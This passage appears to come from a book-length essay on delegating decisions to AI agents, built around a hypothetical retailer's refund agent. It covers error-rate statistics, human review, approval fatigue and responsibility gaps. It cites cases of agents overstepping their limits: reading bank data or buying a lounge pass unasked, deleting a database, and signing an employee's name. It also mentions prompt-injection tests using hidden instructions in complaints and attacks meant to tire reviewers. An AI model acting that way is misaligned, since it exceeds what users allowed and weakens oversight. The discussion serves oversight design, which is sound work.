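Suppose an agent has a true error rate *p*, and an employee checks *n* of its decisions. If the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

This shortcut is called the rule of three. If the agent's error rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%.

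| Cases checked without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong decisions this allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (acne pilot, prior approval) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (renewal pilot, prior approval) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (acne pilot, start of sampling) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 (renewal pilot, start of sampling) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

So even if the retailer's agent handled 500 requests without a mistake, it could still make 60 wrong decisions in a month of 10,000 requests. The true number could be far lower, but 500 cases are too few to show that. The table counts one decision per patient or customer.

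The rule also helps set a gate. Suppose the finance director will accept an error rate of up to 2%. About 150 cases without an error would be enough to show that the agent meets this limit. But an agent with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, would get through 150 cases without an error only 22% of the time. The retailer would reject a good agent in most trials or, more likely, repeat the trial until the agent passed, which would make the test worthless.

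A larger trial that tolerates some errors is fairer. If the retailer checks 1,000 cases and allows up to 12 errors, an agent with a 2% error rate still has less than a 5% chance of passing, while an agent with a 1% error rate passes about 79% of the time. At three minutes a case, the larger trial takes 50 hours of staff time and costs €1,250, compared with seven and a half hours and about €190 for the smaller one. This is still much less than the €10,200 a month that a 2% error rate costs the retailer.

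### Why past results may not carry over

The calculation treats all errors alike, but some are far worse than others. Suppose the agent sends one customer's address and order history to a stranger once in every 5,000 requests. The retailer has a 90% chance of seeing no such case in 500 requests, and would then face about two a month. Waiting for severe errors to turn up in ordinary work takes too long and harms people. Testers should instead create the conditions for them, for example by using a complaint that contains hidden instructions or two customers who share a name. These tests can reveal a weakness, but they don't measure how often it will cause errors in ordinary work, because the testers chose the cases.

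The checked cases also have to resemble the later ones. The first 100 people to sign up for an acne app may be younger, or better at photographing their skin, than the next 10,000. A trial at the retailer in May includes no Christmas presents and no extended returns period. And once dishonest customers learn that the agent accepts a certain kind of photograph, they will send more photographs like that, and the error rate will rise even though the agent hasn't changed.

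Cases that tend to go right or wrong together provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Suppose the 500 requests came in groups of ten, each about a single faulty product, and the agent got each group either all right or all wrong. The retailer would have only 50 independent cases, so the upper bound would be 6%, not 0.6%.

A change to the agent weakens the evidence as well. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. This may be sensible, but the tuned system would approve some cases that the earlier version passed to physicians. The earlier approvals don't show whether it gets these cases right, so physicians would need to start their review over for them.

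Replacing the model is a bigger change. A new model may make different mistakes from the old one, even if both come from the same developer, so the retailer shouldn't assume that the old model's record still applies. The retailer can first run the new model on past requests with known answers, which takes hours, and then run it on current ones without acting on its decisions.

### When agents fail together

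The organisation can also face a risk that doesn't show in each agent's good record. Suppose the retailer has thirty agents, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault in any month. If the faults are independent, the retailer should expect one about every three months and almost never more than two at once. If all thirty run on the same model and the fault is in that model, the retailer may see nothing for years and then lose all thirty in one day. The average number of faults is the same in both cases, and so is each agent's record before a fault.

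The same problem affects an agent that checks another agent. Suppose the refund agent makes a certain mistake in 5% of cases and a checking agent misses 5% of those mistakes. If the failures are independent, 0.25% of cases go wrong unnoticed. If both agents use the same model and misread the same blurred photographs, the figure could be close to 5%. As with staff and AI, the retailer has to compare the two agents' mistakes on the same cases to measure the overlap. A checker built on a different model may help, but different models can also fail on the same cases.

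To limit the damage, the retailer can install a new model version for one agent at a time, starting with an agent whose errors do little harm. It also needs a way to work without the agents. The refund agent decides about 280 requests a day by itself, which would take staff 14 hours. A returns team could probably take on that work for a few days if it still knew how to do it. If all thirty agents stopped at once, staff might be unable to cover the work, and managers would feel pressure to turn faulty agents back on. When the retailer promotes an agent, it should therefore ask whether it could cope if that agent and the others that share its model went back a stage together.

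### Changing authority by degrees

Stages move an agent's authority in jumps. Matthew Dixon proposes varying it continuously in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*. The organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from a validated reference, such as an existing credit model that it has already tested:

executed decision = *w* × AI recommendation + (1 − *w*) × validated reference.

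The weight *w* runs from 0, where the organisation ignores the AI's recommendation, to 1, where it follows the recommendation fully. Suppose the AI recommends a credit limit of €10,000 for a customer, the reference model recommends €6,000, and *w* is 0.25. The customer's limit is then 0.25 × €10,000 + 0.75 × €6,000 = €7,000. If the AI's recent recommendations turn out badly and *w* falls to 0.1, the limit drops to €6,400.

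Choosing *w* is the difficult part. Dixon treats it as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions without knowing the true state of affairs. The organisation can't directly observe the conditions it is operating in, so it estimates their probabilities and updates them as results arrive. It sets *w* using those probabilities, the AI's track record and the consequences of being wrong. The AI's reported confidence is not meant to raise *w* by itself.

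In simulations, Dixon compared this adaptive policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight, a threshold based on the AI's confidence, and rules in the style of US banking guidance on models. All six had the same information and objective, and differed only in how they set the AI's authority. The adaptive policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler method called Bayesian shrinkage did better, because it moved back towards the reference immediately.

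Dixon defined the score, "governance utility", in the same paper and designed the adaptive policy to maximise that kind of objective, so the policy's good results are not very surprising. Dixon also replayed historical market data, and the adaptive policy's investment performance was competitive with the alternatives. This suggests that the added caution need not reduce returns much, but it isn't evidence that the method earns more. Neither test involved an organisation using the method on live decisions.

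A blend needs other controls too. If a forged income statement leads the AI to recommend a credit limit of €100,000, the blended limit at a weight of 0.25 is still €29,500, almost five times the reference, so the lender would want a hard cap. The lender also needs to keep the reference valid. If staff stop maintaining the old credit model because the AI seems better, reducing *w* will shift decisions back to a model that no longer works.

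Many decisions can't be averaged. If the AI would refund €64 for the cracked kettle and the reference would refuse, giving the AI a weight of 0.25 produces a refund of €16, which is wrong on either view. The retailer can't close a quarter of an account, and a physician can't treat acne by mixing two prescriptions according to how much she trusts each prescriber. An organisation could instead follow the AI in a random quarter of cases. That would allow a fair comparison, but it would treat similar customers differently by chance. A simpler option for the retailer is to raise the refund limit from €50 to €100 and then to €200, which extends the AI's authority gradually and still gives each customer one complete decision.

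### Authority that grows without a decision

An agent can also gain real authority while its official stage stays the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users.

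A reassuring explanation for the pattern is that people learn when to trust the agent and switch from approving every step to watching and intervening. The pattern could also arise partly because people who keep using the tool differ from those who give up. But under either explanation, the agent's authority grew through many individual choices, without a formal approval step. This way of working is safer for programmers, who can often test or undo an agent's work, than it would be for payments.

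The same thing could happen at the retailer. A supervisor who approves refunds above €200 might spend three minutes on each in January and ten seconds in June. The authorisation record would still show the agent at the approval stage, but in practice the agent would be acting almost unsupervised. The retailer can watch for this by measuring how long approvals take and how often supervisors open the photographs. If the times fall sharply, the finance director should either restore proper checks or put the agent through the gate for the next stage.

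Organisations may also want to measure how independently the agent behaves. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score based on how much users delegate to, consult and collaborate with an agent. Because the score is continuous, a company can track it from the agent's development to its retirement and notice a gradual rise that fixed levels would not show.

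They tried the score in a simulation of the beer game, a classic exercise in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. More autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. Companies nearer the factory benefited from more autonomous agents, while those nearer the customer did worse. This simulation can't settle how much autonomy a refund agent should have, but it suggests that an organisation should test the benefit of each promotion as well as its safety, because an agent can pass the gate and still be more useful at the stage it is leaving.

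## Does human review keep people in control?

Organisations often promise that a person will review what their AI agents do. A supervisor who now spends ten seconds on each large refund, instead of three minutes, still approves every one on paper. The value of the promise depends on when the review happens and what the reviewer is able to do.

### Before, during or after the action

A person can approve an action before it takes effect, monitor the agent and stop it if necessary, or review its decisions afterwards. At the retailer, a supervisor approves refunds above €200, an operations owner watches payments and can cancel the agent's credential, and an employee checks a sample of past decisions.

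Approval can prevent a single bad refund, but it makes customers wait. Monitoring works best for faults that form a visible pattern, such as a burst of identical payments, but it would rarely reveal one wrong refund on a normal day. Later review can find wrongful refusals and slow changes in the error rate, though some customers will already have lost out. In each case the reviewer needs information, competence, time and the power to refuse.

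| | Approval beforehand | Monitoring | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The photograph and courier record, as well as the agent's summary | Live totals, with alerts for unusual ones | The full record, including refusals |
| Competence | Can tell a cracked casing from a scratched one | Knows what a normal day looks like | Knows which returns policy applied at the time |
| Time | Several minutes per request | Can react before the damage is done | Protected hours every week |
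| Power | Can refuse or ask for more evidence | Can stop the agent without permission | Can compensate customers and get the agent's authority narrowed |

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, set a similar test for approval. The person approving must be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, request further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it to someone more senior. Otherwise, they warn, the approval step risks becoming "ceremonial".

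A supervisor may also have the power to refuse a refund but good reason to approve it, for example if her manager counts how many refunds she clears per hour and each refusal requires a written explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. The retailer should therefore make refusing a refund as quick as approving it.

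### How many reviewers does the retailer need?

The quick checks in earlier examples took three minutes each. A full review, in which an employee opens the photograph, reads the customer's message and checks the courier record, takes about five. Fully reviewing all 10,000 requests a month takes about 833 hours. If each reviewer works 150 hours a month, the retailer needs five to six of them, at a cost of about €20,800. Reviewing only the 1,500 requests above the limit takes 125 hours and costs €3,125, so one person could do it.

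Those averages are possible only if somebody has enough time. About 50 of the 1,500 requests arrive each day, which is a little over four hours of work. A supervisor with one hour between other duties can give each request 72 seconds. If 150 arrive the day after a sale, even a whole eight-hour shift allows only about three minutes each.

The problem grows with the number of agents. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise, to AI agents. They ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. Thirty agents that each sent as many cases to human review as the refund agent would need 25 full-time reviewers.

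For monitoring, reaction time matters more than total hours. The daily cap blocks runaway payments in about two minutes. A person who needs five minutes to notice the fault, understand it and cancel the credential would be too late to stop them. The cap therefore has to protect the money, and the person's job is to find the cause and decide when the agent can safely restart.

### Why reviewers miss errors

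Even with enough time, people tend to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A supervisor makes an error of commission if she approves a €640 refund on the agent's recommendation although the photograph shows a different washing machine. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks an obvious fraud because the agent's summary contains no warning.

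Critics raised this problem before companies had many AI agents to supervise. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms require more of overseers than they can deliver, and can make faulty systems look safe. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite Green in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and make a similar complaint, that current governance frameworks list what an overseer must be able to do but barely address whether anyone could do it at every decision.

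Older experiments supported this doubt. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were more promising when people outperformed the AI and when the task was to create content. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they largely predate today's agents.

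"The better of the two" is also a demanding standard. If an employee is right in 80% of cases, the AI in 90% and the pair in 86%, the AI has improved the employee's decisions, but her review has made the AI's decisions less accurate. A retailer that already has the agent needs to know how review affects the agent's accuracy.

Reviewers can also trust an AI system too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The study concludes that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

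People and AI systems can still do better together than alone if they form their opinions separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. A supervisor who reads the agent's recommendation before looking at the file loses some of that advantage.

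### Approval fatigue

Coding agents provide some of the best recent evidence on human approval, because they often ask permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported an experiment in August 2026 with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

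An automated check blocked 937 (89.0%) of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught just six that the check allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share of commands caught to 89.6%.

Anthropic was announcing a feature that replaces permission requests with this check, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people might be more careful with their own files. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

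In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are routine and probably deserve approval, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but people may also think harder about one substantial decision than about a long series of small ones. In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

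Non-programmers have this problem too. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of these overreaching actions, or 32% excluding a fairly harmless call to the airport that nearly everyone approved.

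Another group in the experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. In total, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead. The comparison between groups is imperfect, because Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the group with rules. But people in every group reported a high level of control, so an organisation can't rely on its reviewers' impression that they are in charge.

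Attackers could exploit tired reviewers too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers down or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. At the retailer, fraudsters might submit a hundred ordinary claims above €200 before submitting a false one.

### Reviewing finished work

A reviewer can also fail despite working hard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The programmers had been told that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but they fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

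Knowing the programming language seemed to help. Those who rated themselves advanced in it fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 17% for beginners, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. At the retailer, knowing the returns policy may matter more than knowing how to use the agent.

A visible failure made the programmers more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. If the pattern holds, a more reliable agent will be harder to supervise, because its failures are too rare to keep anyone alert. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in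 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails.

Explaining an AI's advice can make reviewers more accurate overall but worse at catching its errors. In Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time, explanations would improve overall accuracy by about 3.4 points. A supervisor probably needs the original evidence, such as a photograph, more than a persuasive explanation of it.

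### A trial in which redesigned review worked

Swedish breast screening shows that people and AI can divide review successfully. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

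| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI-supported group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also gives the detection rates in the first row. That is an average of about 1.12 readings per scan instead of two, so roughly one scan in eight still had two readers.

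The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The result did meet the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse on this measure.

Some features of the trial limit how far the retailer can copy it. A radiologist read every scan, and the AI made no final decision. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*. The AI both scored the scans and marked suspicious areas, so the overall results don't show how much each function contributed. The retailer could have one employee check ordinary refunds above €200 and two check those with signs of fraud, but the trial would not justify paying the ordinary ones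 unchecked.

Risk scores also need maintenance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 British sites ran a Google mammography system alongside normal care, the cases differed enough from the earlier data that the system's thresholds needed recalibrating. An agent that chooses which refunds people review could start sending them the wrong ones after products or customers change.

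### Sending people the right cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested the idea of concentrating review on uncertain cases. In an online experiment, people judged whether statements were true, with or without an AI's estimate. When the AI was confident, people would have been more accurate if they had followed it. The best arrangement let the AI decide those cases and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases added almost nothing. People put in less effort when they saw a confident estimate, as the model by Athey and colleagues predicts, but the effect was too small to make hiding the estimate worthwhile.

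The retailer's agent decides 8,500 requests a month. At an error rate of 2%, it gets 170 of them wrong. If half of those errors are among the 500 requests it is least sure about, a careful review of these could find up to 85 errors in about 42 hours. A random 500 would contain about ten. Choosing requests by confidence depends on the agent's confidence matching how often it is right, so the retailer should also review a small random sample. Otherwise nobody would see the errors that the agent makes confidently.

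The experiment counted every mistake equally, which a retailer can't do. A person should still review consequential actions, such as closing an account, even when the agent is confident. But sending people too many actions can make their review less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who tires, and found that more dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action than when the reviewer was sent about two-thirds of all actions. This result follows from how the simulation assumes people tire.

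Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. A supervisor could look at the order and photograph, decide on the refund, and only then see the agent's answer. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for expensive or doubtful refunds. The Singapore Consensus lists other ways to improve oversight, including flagging irreversible actions and reviewing plans before they are carried out. For example, a supervisor at the retailer could approve one rule for refunding 300 recalled kettles instead of approving 300 separate refunds.

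### Keeping reviewers alert and skilled

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting cases with known answers, such as fake refund requests. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* relays a recommendation that companies periodically insert errors into an AI's output, record whether reviewers catch them and share the results anonymously. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted cases can expose weak review. Some evidence suggests that feedback also improves review. After the first three tasks, the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues saw how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the gain.

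The retailer could plant 20 fake requests a month among the 1,500 that people review, using test orders so that an approval pays nobody. Reviewing them would take 100 minutes. Twenty cases are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 90% of errors from one who catches 14%, but not from one who catches 80%, because the 80% reviewer would still find at least 18 of the 20 about a fifth of the time.

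Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% early in a session to 5% later, which suggests that shorter sessions could help. The experiment didn't test rotation, and the benefit of rotation there would be limited because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

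The retailer can also match the agent's pace to that of its reviewers. A supervisor who spends five minutes on each refund can review 12 an hour. If the agent passes on 30 an hour after a sale, 72 will be waiting after four hours, which is six hours of work. The system should keep those refunds on hold and tell customers about the delay. If it approved them automatically after a time limit, the smallest share of refunds would be reviewed on the busiest days.

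A minimum time per review is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for it is indirect. The programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but fixing a defect also takes time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, notes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. A supervisor could also leave the page open until the button becomes active.

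Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that organisations protect their reviewers' expertise. The retailer could withhold the agent's draft on one in twenty of the requests it passes on and have the supervisor decide from the file alone. At ten minutes each, these 75 requests a month would take 12.5 hours. That might be enough to keep an experienced supervisor in practice, but a new employee who has only seen the agent's drafts would first need to spend some time deciding refunds without them.

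## Does delegating decisions to AI leave nobody responsible?

A supervisor who has 72 seconds to review each refund will approve some bad ones. It seems unfair to blame her for all of them, but it is hard to say who else deserves the blame. Nobody can punish the agent, its developer never saw the requests, and the head of customer service did not know which refunds would go wrong. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

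### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*. With an ordinary machine, he writes, the operator is responsible for what happens if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded. The manual gives the operator control over the machine by describing what it will do.

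Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control each action.
3. Nobody else has enough control either.
4. Therefore, nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the machine's actions.

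One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can show that the software improves average waiting times, but could not have predicted this delay. Because such a system learns by trial and error, some of its mistakes are a normal part of its operation, not defects.

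Matthias thinks putting a person in charge of the machine does not help if the machine acts too fast for its supervisor or has more information. He also thinks society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. He concludes that people have to find some way to deal with the responsibility gap, both morally and legally.

The second premise only partly fits today's AI agents. The model behind a typical refund agent does not change from one request to the next. Its behaviour is still hard to predict, but mainly because nobody can fully interpret what it learned in training.

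It is also debatable how much a person must foresee to be blamed. A finance director who accepts a 2% error rate knows that about 170 of the agent's decisions each month will be wrong, but not which ones. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge because a statistic about lifts can't rule out an error by a particular lift. But the director can set up an appeals process or a compensation fund without knowing in advance which customers will be affected. Matthias's argument is therefore more convincing about single decisions than about the policy that produced them.

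### Many hands

Large organisations had a similar problem long before they used AI. Political theorists call it the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that no single person seems to deserve the blame. Suppose the retailer's policy team extends the returns period in December and announces the change on the staff website. An analyst has already written the agent's instructions from the October policy, and a tester checks them using requests from May. The agent then wrongly refuses 300 customers, although each employee did their job reasonably well.

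Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias described only one of four gaps. The table applies their distinction to the refusals.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How it could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blame for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | Each employee has a fair excuse |
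| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | The employee who answers a customer's complaint cannot say why the agent refused |
| Public accountability | A public body's duty to explain itself to a forum that can question and judge it | Does not apply to a retailer; a benefits agency might be unable to explain a contractor's secret software |
| Active responsibility | Preventing harm and promoting shared goals beforehand | The engineers think only about speed, and nobody asks which customers the agent might wrongly refuse |

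These gaps need different remedies. A better explanation of the agent's decisions would help the employee with the complaint, but it would not make anybody culpable. A fine might motivate the engineers next time without telling the customers what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry most that people who can always offer a good excuse have less incentive to be careful.

They also point out that gaps in responsibility can arise without machine learning. When a public agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from the officials who meet citizens to the programmers and data analysts who turn the law into software. Their work is less visible, and a citizen with a complaint may not know whom to ask.

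### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how this can happen with very simple software. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

This calculation fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman claims benefits while unemployed for half the year, then earns A$26,000 in the other half. Averaging assigns her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden A$13,000, and she has to find old payslips to prove otherwise. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

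The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Holmes, 2023) describes several warnings about the scheme's legality and what happened to them. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that income averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that reached the Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said the scheme needed no new legislation. In 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, which kept the question out of a higher court, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level. In 2018, a law firm sent the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, and officials never asked for a final version. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until late 2019, when it was about to lose a court case.

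The commission made findings against individuals. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal forward, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled. He rejects that finding. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, did nothing of substance when she learned of information that showed the scheme was illegal. In a sealed chapter, the commission recommended referring some individuals for possible civil or criminal proceedings. In 2024, a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct.

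A 2020 settlement provided refunds and A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers fund these payments, so the people who ignored the warnings bear almost none of the cost.

This scheme used no machine learning, and anyone could have checked its formula by hand. People had the knowledge and control that blame requires, but each warning went to someone who could set it aside without having to reply. It took a commission with the power to demand documents and question witnesses to establish who had received the warnings, and a customer who is wrongly refused a refund has no such help.

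The software probably also made the claims look more certain than they were. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, note that a machine's output can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules, even though the machine does not understand its role. Under Robodebt, the department's procedure turned an average into a debt.

### Who could answer instead?

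One reply to Matthias is that the people who choose to delegate answer for that choice. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) compares modern AI with mythical and mechanical figures such as the Golem, and concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design and govern artificial agents. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) add that calling a system "autonomous" can hide the decisions these people and institutions make. If an agent deletes a live database, explaining the deletion by saying that the agent acted autonomously leaves out the people who set its permissions, designed its training and approved its use.

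This reply works well when the type of failure was foreseeable, but less well when an agent does something no reasonable person would have thought to test. Andon Labs could hardly have predicted that its café agent would sign an employee's name on official emails, but it bore more responsibility when the agent did so again.

It is also unclear how much care is enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges. A bridge can collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as technically feasible, both in total and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some responsibility gaps are acceptable, but object that the comparison assumes a settled standard of reasonable care, which engineers have for bridges but people are still debating for AI agents.

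Another reply is that an organisation can itself be responsible, even if none of its members is. Philip Pettit, in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), argues that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, has the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and has enough control to act on that judgement. The retailer meets these conditions because it can decide how to treat refused customers, has their records, and can change the agent. It could therefore be to blame for the 300 refusals even if the policy team, the analyst and the tester all have good excuses.

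But holding a company such as the retailer responsible changes behaviour only if the company passes some of that responsibility on to the people inside who can fix the problem. A company has "no soul to blame and no body to kick", a phrase Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote. Shareholders pay its fines, and a manager who made a reckless decision can avoid blame when the company is held collectively guilty.

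People could also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that a senior officer could volunteer to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does and accept any punishment. A named owner at the retailer makes a milder version of this promise, which guarantees that customers have someone to turn to and gives the owner a strong reason to demand tests.

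Agreeing to answer for a harm doesn't make a person culpable for it, though. A parent who promises to pay for any window their child breaks owes the money but didn't break the window. An organisation could also pressure a junior employee to accept responsibility, or choose someone who doesn't understand the system. The arrangement is fair only if the person who accepts responsibility has the power to limit or stop the agent and is free to refuse the role.

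### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes people blame the wrong person for a system's failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human position that absorbs the blame for a system its holder had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

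One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made serious mistakes in handling the plane. But automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them just when the sensors had failed. Public accounts that blame only "pilot error" leave out how the system's design contributed to the crash.

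Tomašev and colleagues warn that organisations might add people to chains of AI agents merely to absorb liability. The retailer's supervisor, who has 72 seconds to review each refund, could be in this position. If she approves a false claim for €900, her name is on the payment, and dismissing her is cheaper than hiring a second reviewer.

Some reviewers who take the blame deserve part of it and are not in a crumple zone. The supervisor deserves some blame if she had ten minutes, the original photograph and the power to refuse, but approved the claim without looking. A practical test is whether a competent person in the same position would probably have caught the error. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment missed the dangerous command. When most people would fail at a job, disciplining whoever was on duty does little to prevent the next failure.

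### The Minab strike

The most serious recent dispute over responsibility for an AI-assisted decision concerns a US airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran. Two cruise missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other counts differ. In March, Turse (2026) reported at least 175 deaths in *Pentagon Report* and attributed the strike to a US "targeting error".

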